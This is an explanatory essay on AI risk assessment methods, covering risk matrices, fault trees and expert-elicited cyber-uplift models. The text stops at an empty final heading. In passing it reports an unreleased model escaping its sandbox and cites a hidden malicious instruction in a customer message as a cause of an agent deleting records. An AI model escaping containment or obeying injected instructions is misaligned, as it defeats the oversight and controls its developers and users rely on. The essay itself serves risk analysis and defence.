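# Qualitative and quantitative risk assessment over the life cycle of an AI system

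## Risk, ways of assessing it, and the stages of an AI system's life

Risk assessment means finding out what can go wrong with a system, how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. It is one part of risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning (setting the criteria), identification (listing the sources of harm), analysis (estimating likelihood and consequence), evaluation (comparing the estimate with the criteria) and mitigation (reducing any risk that is too high).

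An assessor can give the result of a risk assessment in words ("high risk"), in scores, or in probabilities and losses. These forms differ in how much effort they take to produce and in which decisions they can settle. Timing also matters, because developers know much less about an AI system before they train it than after the public has used it for a year.

### The three questions

The definition of risk that most engineers use goes back to two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list:

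$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 has nearly the same idea, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. (ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which lets in good outcomes too. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower version for AI safety.)

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence and kept the two quantities separate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million have the same product, but losing $1 billion could bankrupt a company that could easily absorb the smaller loss. An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage. They considered a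 single curve insufficient and used a family of curves to show the uncertainty in the estimates.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an early attempt to quantify the dangers of American nuclear plants, had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this and proposed adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, with its own probability like the rest. They also pointed out that the complaint applies equally to the alternatives to building reactors, so it cannot by itself favour one option over another.

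Another complaint, common with AI, is that there are too few data to assign probabilities. One reply distinguishes frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that a blind draw will give 632 or lower. That person can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never. On this view, probability is needed precisely when data are scarce. That seems right, but it shows only that an analyst can always state a number, not that the number is good enough to act on or worth the expense of getting.

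### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a large liner, but crossing it is very risky only in the rowboat. They wrote this relationship as risk = hazard / safeguards. The formula illustrates that adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero, and it isn't meant for numerical calculation.

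With AI, the hazard is often a capability, meaning something the model can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which must be expressed in units of harm and likelihood. They found that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities.

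Two products from the AI developer Anthropic illustrate the difference. Early in 2026, the company's executives said that a new model, Claude Mythos, was too capable of harm for public release. In June, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, but an older, already public model answered questions on certain topics, such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has kept the two-product arrangement since. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

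The hazard is the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, which both versions share. The risk depends on who can use that skill, what they want to do with it, what the safeguards stop, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Tests of the underlying model do not determine any of these factors, so they cannot show which product is riskier. Mythos has fewer users, and more is known about them, while Fable has stronger safeguards but a much larger public that may try to get round them.

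Risk in this sense also depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, testing an AI system can change its assessed risk even though the system itself stays the same.

### Words, scores and probabilities

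The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) is a convenient source on the forms an assessment can take. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it for the security of federal information systems.

A *qualitative* assessment uses words or ordered categories, typically from "very low" to "very high". The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell describes its results as adjectives. Decision makers find them easy to understand. But there are few categories, so many different risks get the same label, and two experts may label the same risk differently unless someone has defined each category carefully.

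A *semi-quantitative* assessment uses bands or scores that have meaning only within that assessment. On a scale of 0 to 100, for example, a score of 95 means "very high", and the difference between 70 and 71 means almost nothing. Touzet and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which scores threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on a common grid of likelihood and impact.

A *quantitative* assessment estimates probabilities and losses as numbers, with their uncertainty. The numbers keep their proportions in any context, so a 20% chance is always twice a 10% chance. NIST considers this the best form of assessment for comparing the costs and benefits of different responses. It also warns that quantitative assessment takes expert time and sometimes special tools, and that it loses rigour when the figures include subjective judgements that are not made explicit.

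A hypothetical example shows one risk in all three forms. A company lets an AI coding agent work on its live customer database. The agent might delete records by mistake, and the backups might then fail to restore them. The ratings below follow NIST's tables.

| Form | Statement of the risk |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | A deletion is unlikely, a failed restoration after it is somewhat likely, and the harm would be moderate. Risk: low. |
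| Semi-quantitative | Likelihood of a deletion in the 5–20 band (less than once a year, more than once in ten years); likelihood that harm follows in the 21–79 band; impact in the 21–79 band. Risk: 5–20 out of 100. |
| Quantitative | 0.25 deletions a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a 0.4 chance that restoration fails, and an average loss of $2 million when it does. Expected loss: $200,000 a year (range $80,000 to $400,000). |

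If the company could buy better backups for $50,000 a year, cutting the chance of a failed restoration from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. Even at the lowest deletion rate in the range, the saving would be $60,000, so the purchase would be worthwhile even though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of five. The qualitative rating doesn't help with this decision, because NIST's tables give "low" both before and after the purchase. But if the company only wants to know whether to worry about this agent or about another system rated "very high", the qualitative rating is enough, and it takes an afternoon to produce.

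The weak point of quantitative assessment is the source of its inputs. A company that has run the agent for two years has logs, while one still thinking about buying it has the opinions of its staff and perhaps a risk model to combine them. NIST says that when an organisation is first considering a system, its information may be vague and very uncertain, and a qualitative assessment with only a few factors may be appropriate. Once the organisation has tested the security controls, it can estimate more finely, and a 0–100 scale may suit it better. NIST offers several matching scales so that nobody has to make an early assessment more detailed than the information justifies.

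*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) uses the term "quantitative risk assessment" for standard metrics that an assessor can compute on a finished model, such as its accuracy, its fairness between groups of people, or its resistance to manipulated inputs. The paper compares this to a home inspection, where the inspector does not need to know how the builders worked. Such metrics are useful, but they measure properties of the model, not the probability of harm or the size of the loss. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, they describe hazards and safeguards rather than risk.

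Piorkowski and colleagues are more persuasive on how qualitative and quantitative assessment work together. A doctor asks how the patient feels and also takes blood, and may return to either method after seeing the results of the other. An assessor can likewise use a qualitative assessment to find the two or three risks worth quantifying, and may learn from the calculation that the original description missed something.

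### Four stages and their decisions

The life of an AI system can be divided into planning, training, pre-release testing and operation, though other schemes differ. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) builds on NIST's voluntary framework for AI risks and uses three stages, with testing as part of model building. It separates the stages because some tasks make sense only late in the life cycle, such as monitoring a system in use. For the most capable models, testing can with good reason be treated as its own stage, because a different decision depends on it.

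In **planning**, the developer decides whether to train a model and what kind. The model does not exist yet, so people can only assess a description of it.

During **training**, the main decision is whether to continue. Much of training is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model can acquire dangerous abilities during it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI presents this as an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

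**Pre-release testing** helps developers decide whether and how to release a model. How they release it can matter as much as whether they do. Anthropic's choice with Mythos was ultimately about who would get which version and with what safeguards.

During **operation**, people use the system and the developer decides whether to restrict or withdraw it. Operation includes internal use by the developer's staff as well as public release. Internal use can begin long before release, so the stages overlap. A developer that leaves its first serious assessment until the release decision may already be using the model internally. Internal use and public release also call for different precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists containment for research, alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale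 for external deployment.

### What can wait

Which form of assessment suits each of these decisions depends on what the assessment costs, what information is available at the time, and how much it is likely to improve the decision. These factors do not necessarily favor qualitative assessment early and quantitative assessment late, although NIST's advice on early assessments points in that direction. NIST also observes that late in a system's life, the cost of evaluating a control may exceed the benefit of a better-informed decision. And a rough calculation during planning, when the system is still easy to change, could be more useful than a precise one after release.

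"Wait until we know more" is also ambiguous. A developer can postpone a detailed analysis, a decision, or a safeguard, and can postpone any one of them without the others. The company with the coding agent could restrict it to a copy of the database today, leave the decision about live access until the spring, and never calculate an expected loss. It could instead commission a thorough calculation and postpone the safeguard until that is finished, bearing the risk of an agent with full access to customer records in the meantime.

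OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for a critical cybersecurity capability. The company had also just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without waiting for a final classification, it began securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

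The consequences of delaying a decision depend on the stage. Until a developer decides to train a model, the model does not exist. If the developer delays a release, the public has no access, although internal use may continue. But a training run or public service continues until somebody stops it, even while the decision is delayed. Anyone who defers the analysis of a running system therefore needs some safeguard in place until the analysis is finished.

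## Qualitative and semi-quantitative ratings

To choose a temporary safeguard, a developer needs at least a list of what could go wrong, usually made through a structured qualitative analysis. Analysts look for hazards, trace the causes and consequences of each, rate the risks for likelihood and severity, and rank them. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating, so that a colleague can check the rating and revise it when the system changes.

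A hazard that nobody lists in the first step never gets a rating or a number. To identify hazards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, suggest hiring experienced specialists who can connect a new system with past incidents, and working through a checklist. Their catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI, which covers topics from training data to cybersecurity, can serve as the checklist, though they warn that it is only a starting point.

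For the second step, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard from the event and its consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Before the release, a malicious person has to get the model's help and then make the pathogen, and a safeguard could interrupt either action.

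### Failure modes, bow ties and control loops

Engineers have several standard techniques for this tracing. Some, such as fault trees and event trees, can also include probabilities, but the techniques below work without them.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts take each part of a system in turn and ask how it could fail, what the effect would be, and whether anyone would notice. For the company that lets an AI coding agent work on its live customer database, the list might include an agent that misreads "remove the test accounts", a backup job that stopped running in March, and a restoration script that nobody updated after the last change to the database. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite two earlier adaptations of FMEA to AI. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks,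 the standard tests of AI systems. Its method lists ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and assumes that each has the highest likelihood. The benchmark's developers can earn a lower rating only by taking steps to address the problem.

A *bow-tie analysis* places one unwanted event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts draw a line from each cause to the event and from the event to each consequence, then mark preventive controls on the left-hand lines and reactive controls on the right-hand lines. If the event is "the agent deletes live customer records", one cause might be a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message, and the preventive control might be a rule that a person must approve every deletion. Backups would be a reactive control against permanent loss. The diagram makes it easy to spot lines with no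 control and controls that several lines depend on.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) examines how people and machines control one another. It works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the ways a control could fail to have its intended effect, including cases where no part is broken. Suppose an employee must approve each command before the agent runs it. The agent shows a short summary of each command, the last 500 summaries were harmless, and the employee now approves each one in two seconds. The control has stopped working, even though the agent, the approval screen and the employee are all doing what the company asked. An FMEA could easily miss this because it looks for failures part by part. Chin recommends STPA for risks that arise from feedback and cascades, and considers traditional techniques adequate for risks that follow a direct path from cause to harm.

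### What a risk matrix can rank

After the tracing, analysts rate and rank the risks, most commonly with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or label, typically green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and red for unacceptable ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies that want to build human-level AI.

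A single cell of a risk matrix can give the same colour to risks of very different sizes. For example, a cell might cover likelihoods of 1–10% and losses of $1–100 million. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, while a 10% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million, a thousand times as much.

A matrix can also rank risks in neighbouring cells in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $90 million (expected loss $8.1 million) falls in the cell just described. An 11% chance of losing $2 million (expected loss $220,000) falls in the next likelihood category up, so it may get the more alarming colour.

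In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out how far careful design can fix this. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his reasoning. Let severity $x$ and likelihood $y$ each run from 0 to 1, and let risk be their product. Points with the same risk $n$ lie on a downward-sloping curve, $y = n/x$. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so no grid can follow these curves, and no colouring can rank every pair of risks correctly.

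Cox therefore set a much weaker requirement, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Under this requirement, a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell, because an equal-risk curve through the middle of the shared edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. For a similar reason, no red cell can be in the bottom row or the left column. Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn green directly into red, and the red and green cells should follow the equal-risk curves as closely as a grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 matrix meets all three conditions: green along the whole bottom row and left column, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

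That scheme is logically consistent but unsuitable for catastrophes. With three equal likelihood bands, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome falls in the bottom row and is rated green, because the axis starts at zero and rises in equal steps. A matrix whose bands rise by factors of ten from a floor above zero can have a red cell in its bottom row, although it still cannot rank every pair of risks correctly.

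Few designers seem to check whether their matrices are consistent. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, found that most published matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. According to the review, no scientific method exists for choosing the ranges, so many practitioners copy them from their company's manual.

### When the ranking is worse than chance

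Cox's most quoted result is that a matrix can rank risks worse than a coin toss. This happens when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the frequent risks are mild and the grave ones are rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example. A 2×2 matrix rates a risk "low" if both likelihood and severity are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. The risks all lie on the line

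$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}$$

Let both axes run from 0 to 1 with the division at 0.5, and let $z = 0.75$. A risk with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated "low" and has a product of 0.14. A risk with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.10 is rated "medium" but has a product of only 0.065. Every "medium" risk on the line has a smaller product than every "low" one, so whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it puts them in the wrong order. Random guessing would be right half the time.

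Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because people fix the causes of disasters that keep happening, so the disasters that remain are rare. A general-purpose chatbot has a similar profile. It makes many small errors and might one day give a user real help with a weapon.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the result on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, the same spread as in the $1–100 million cell above. But the matrix correctly ranked the "medium" infections above the "low" ones. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive"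 decisions. That seems a fair reading of one data set, but it is only mild reassurance for AI, because the real infections included no high or very high risks, which a developer most needs to rate correctly.

The rating also depends on what the analyst counts as one event. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but a single one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak is rated "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

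*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out the same ambiguity in European law. The probability that one conversation with an AI system causes harm can be tiny while the probability that at least one conversation in a year causes harm is high. Most people would call serious harm very unlikely if it occurred in one conversation in ten million, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would cause ten serious harms daily. An assessor who rates likelihood as "very low" therefore has to state the unit, such as per conversation or per year.

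### Multiplied scores

Many organisations number their categories and multiply the numbers. In FMEA, for example, analysts score each failure's severity from 1 to 10, multiply that by scores for other factors, such as how hard the failure is to detect, and call the product the risk priority number. Krisper objects that these scores are ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, they show the order but not the size of the gaps, so adding or multiplying them is meaningless.

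The error can change the ranking. Suppose risk A scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, and risk B scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores ranks B higher, 9 to 8. But the four severity levels could equally be numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, since their order would be the same. A would then rank higher, 16 to 12, although the risks themselves have not changed.

An AI example comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard from 1 to 64:

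$$\text{Risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

The middle bracket is the severity score, which does not depend on the number of people harmed. A permanent, sudden harm gets the same severity whether it affects one person or a million. The last bracket mixes in a separate factor, how easily the harm would be noticed. Krisper also criticizes FMEA for this, arguing that a hazard does not become less severe because it is easy to detect.

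In NVIDIA's sample entry, a disinformation hazard starts at 49 and falls to 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds an invisible watermark. No combination of the permitted scores multiplies to 49, although the entry is only a template. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figure for one risk means little and that the comparison between risks matters, but arbitrary numbering can distort that comparison. Readers can safely learn from the entry that three controls are in place and which factor each should reduce, but they can't conclude from the fall in the score that nine-tenths of the risk has gone.

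### Words for probabilities

Using words instead of numbers avoids the false arithmetic, but people interpret the words differently. The publisher Wolters Kluwer cites a 2009 experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por in which readers estimated the probability that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change meant by "very likely". Their estimates ranged from 0.43 to 0.99, while the panel defines the term as a probability of more than 0.9.

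Readers in these studies also tended to interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, so "very unlikely" suggested a higher probability to them. Printing the numerical range next to the word helps, takes little effort and has no obvious drawback. In a follow-up experiment published in 2012, the same three researchers found that readers who saw both the word and the range agreed more with each other and with the panel's definitions.

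Even a defined term can be too imprecise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10%, which includes both one in twenty and one in twenty million. If the outcome is a catastrophe, that difference may decide whether a project should go ahead. When a developer such as Anthropic calls a risk "very low", readers need to know what probability the company means.

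A vague boundary between rating categories can substantially change development effort, even in routine engineering. Krisper describes a rating scheme for car safety in which one exposure category is "a few times a year" and the next is "once a month or more". A situation that drivers meet six times a year could belong in either. For a borderline component, choosing the lower category can reduce the required safety level by one step, which by his account halves the development effort. This gives an engineer under pressure an incentive to choose the lower category.

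### Numerical bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present a detailed semi-quantitative method for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace but ask for broad bands rather than exact probabilities, which they consider falsely precise for unprecedented events.

The assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world, and areas of possible impact. For each entry they write scenarios, that is, chains of steps from the system to a harm. They then estimate the steps separately and combine them:

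$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Suppose a model certainly has a dangerous skill, the chance that somebody misuses it within a year is 1 in 50, and the chance that the misuse then succeeds is 1 in 10. The scenario has a likelihood of 1 in 500, which falls in likelihood level 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100). Most levels span a factor of ten, from level 8 (above 1 in 10) down to level 1 (as low as 1 in 100 million). Level 0 is for events that are practically impossible.

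The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The bands get wider as the harm gets worse, from a factor of 20 in the first to more than 140 in the fifth. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression to reflect how harm from AI could cascade through society. The levels also have equivalents in money, jobs and other kinds of damage. The table for jobs contains an error, since level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work and level 5 at 15,000. The scale is for harm to society, so the coding agent's $2 million accident would fall below the lowest level, which begins at $10 million.

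A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the misuse scenario would kill 10,000 people, its severity level is 3 and its risk level is 5. The assessors must record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Members of a team first make their estimates independently. If the estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons and use the highest well-justified estimate. A report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of capabilities or impacts, and a separate log keeps every scenario.

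With these bands, two assessors who both write "likelihood level 6" mean the same thing, and a reader can disagree with them about a particular step. Very small probabilities no longer all fall into one category. Because each band has numerical limits, anyone can calculate the highest and lowest expected harm that a rating allows. The written assumptions may be the most useful part, because they let a colleague find every scenario that depended on a filter that stopped 70% of attacks in testing if a new technique defeats that filter.

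The final risk levels, however, come from a matrix, so they have the problems Cox described. Risk level 6 includes scenarios with about 5 expected deaths and others with about 500,000. An 11% chance of 1,000 deaths (110 expected) gets risk level 7, which is higher than the level 6 given to a 1-in-1,100 chance of 400 million deaths (more than 360,000 expected). Anybody who compares the report cards of two systems by their highest risk level could therefore pick the more dangerous one. Readers can discover the mistake by checking the original bands in the log, but busy readers may look only at the card.

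The report card doesn't add risks up, either, so one scenario at level 5 produces the same headline rating as 40. When estimates differ, keeping the highest is sensible for screening, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for a decision that weighs the risk against a benefit, because the inflated estimate is then treated as the best estimate.

Bands make an estimate easier to state honestly, but they cannot improve the judgements behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have never happened, and that another team might not reproduce the results. They also say that a thorough assessment takes too much time and expertise to be practical for urgent decisions or small organisations.

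### Analysis without a number

Krisper would drop matrices and have analysts estimate numerical ranges from the start. His case is strong against a matrix that somebody fills in and files away, but weaker against the rest of qualitative analysis. He lists overlooked factors as a problem for quantitative methods too, and considers it hard to solve with either approach. Finding such factors takes conversation, checklists and diagrams.

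The discussion can also be worth more than the rating it produces. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices while listing their faults, finds them effective for getting timely results from a workshop. An engineer who rates a failure "unlikely" and an operator who rates it "likely" have probably seen different things, and using the grid gives them a reason to discuss what they have seen. Wolters Kluwer goes further, advising that the time people spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and making sure that the critical controls are reliable. On that view, the bow tie is worth keeping without the scores.

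Some researchers are trying to keep the matrix in use by testing it. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a consistent way to issue warnings from a matrix and evaluate them afterwards. Both work for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, and weather forecasters find out quickly and often whether a warning was justified. AI developers could check their ratings this way for frequent, minor harms, but they will have no outcomes to compare with their ratings for catastrophes.

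A meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) agreed on a compromise of quantifying the AI risks that can be modelled and using systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative approaches fail. This is reasonable, but the choice should depend as much on whether the decision needs a number as on whether one is possible. The company with the coding agent needed a number to judge whether better backups were worth their price. But if it draws a bow tie and learns that nobody has ever tried to restore a backup, it should try this week, whatever the probability of a deletion.

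## How a quantitative risk estimate is made

A bow tie diagram links an unwanted event to its causes and consequences but gives no probabilities. To estimate these, analysts often use fault trees and event trees, which correspond roughly to the diagram's left half (causes) and right half (consequences). According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale application of both.

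### Fault trees and event trees

A *fault tree* starts from the unwanted event and works backwards. At each level the analyst asks what would have to go wrong and joins the answers with a gate. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent and have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

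The company with the AI coding agent put the chance that its backups fail to restore deleted records at 0.4. Suppose restoration fails if the backup job has stopped running (probability 0.25) or the restoration script is out of date (0.2). Either fault alone is enough to lose the data, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate, which gives $1 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Repairing the script would lower the figure to 0.25, and repairing the backup job would lower it to 0.2. If the company bought a second, separate backup service, both services would have to fail before the data was lost, so the analyst would join them with an AND gate.

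An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and works forwards, with a branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Here the initiating event is a deletion (0.25 a year), followed by one branch where the backups work (probability 0.6) and another where they fail (0.4). The company reaches the second branch 0.1 times a year on average and loses $2 million each time, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. This is a long-run average, since the company will lose nothing in most years and the full $2 million in roughly one year in ten.

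### Attempts, steps and losses

For deliberate attacks, analysts can simplify the event tree to a single path on which the attacker has to succeed at every step:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \times \text{loss per success}$$

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to hold companies' data to ransom. They break into the network with probability 0.5, reach the important servers with probability 0.4, and encrypt the data before anyone stops them with probability 0.2. Four attempts succeed in an average year, and at $2 million each they cost $8 million. With help from an AI model, the criminals make 150 attempts and the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. An average year then has 18 successful attempts, which cost $36 million. The uplift, meaning the harm that the AI adds, is $28 million a year.

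None of the inputs more than doubled, but the loss grew by a factor of 4.5. A developer that tested the model on each step separately might find only modest help each time and miss the combined effect. Because the inputs are multiplied, the loss would fall to $18 million if the AI could not help with the last step, and to zero if that step were impossible.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the loss, whatever the others are. A defence that lowered the last probability from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the loss from $36 million to $18 million, and it would still halve the loss if the analyst had overestimated the number of attempts tenfold. The formula can therefore compare two defences fairly reliably even when the total is badly wrong. Judging whether a defence is worth $5 million a year is harder because the answer depends on the total. This defence would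 save $18 million on the original estimate but $1.8 million on the corrected one.

### Six steps from scenario to estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method for filling in this formula. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Ransomware against small firms is the best example to follow because it is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

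The analysts first choose scenarios. They describe each attack by its actor, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in the methodology paper's example. They drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that have been common. The nine remaining scenarios in the cyber study range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

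The second step breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The analysts separate the first two because AI could attract newcomers to crime as well as speed up experienced criminals. To estimate the probability of success, they divide the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Finer stages are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI models. But if the experts each imagine a different way of carrying out a stage, the combined figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

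Third, the analysts estimate a baseline without AI. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, or roughly $102 million a year. Even this baseline is uncertain. The published average ransom payments they consulted ranged from $106,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they cover different years and firm sizes. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one baseline, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and a falsified figure may be easier to spot than an honest error.

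In the fourth step, Murray and colleagues choose measurements of AI ability that could be relevant to each factor. The cyber study uses two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Some factors match neither benchmark well. For example, neither tests persuasion, so the estimate of how well AI would help criminals to extort a payment relies on Cybench's cryptography puzzles. They acknowledge that this is not ideal.

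Fifth, experts translate benchmark results into risk factors. The analysts pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask the experts, for each task, what the factor would be if this were the hardest task the attackers' AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. This procedure, a form of expert elicitation, produces a curve that relates benchmark scores to the risk factor. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can run the benchmark and read the new value off the curve.

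The analysts approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

### Combining uncertain inputs

The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies them and records the result. It does this many times (100,000 in the cyber study), and the results form a distribution, with 90 per cent of them between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Multiplying the best guesses alone would not show this spread and would often underestimate the average, because a factor such as the number of attackers can be far above the best guess but not far below it.

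When factors are multiplied together, independent errors in them partly cancel. Suppose an analyst estimates five factors and is 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the product could be out by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. If the errors are independent, and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is only a factor of $2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$ either way. An expert's errors probably are not independent, since someone who expects AI to help criminals a lot may expect it at every stage. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in each draw from the same expert.

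Their simulation represents uncertainty about the average annual loss, but not random variation from year to year. A 95th percentile of $1 billion therefore means a 5% chance that the average annual loss exceeds $1 billion, not a 5% chance that next year's loss does. The methodology paper gives the probability of exceeding a given annual loss as an example of the method's output, but to estimate it for a particular year, the analysts would have to simulate the random variation too. They also expect to underestimate the total loss where rare attacks do enormous damage, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

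### What the cyber study found

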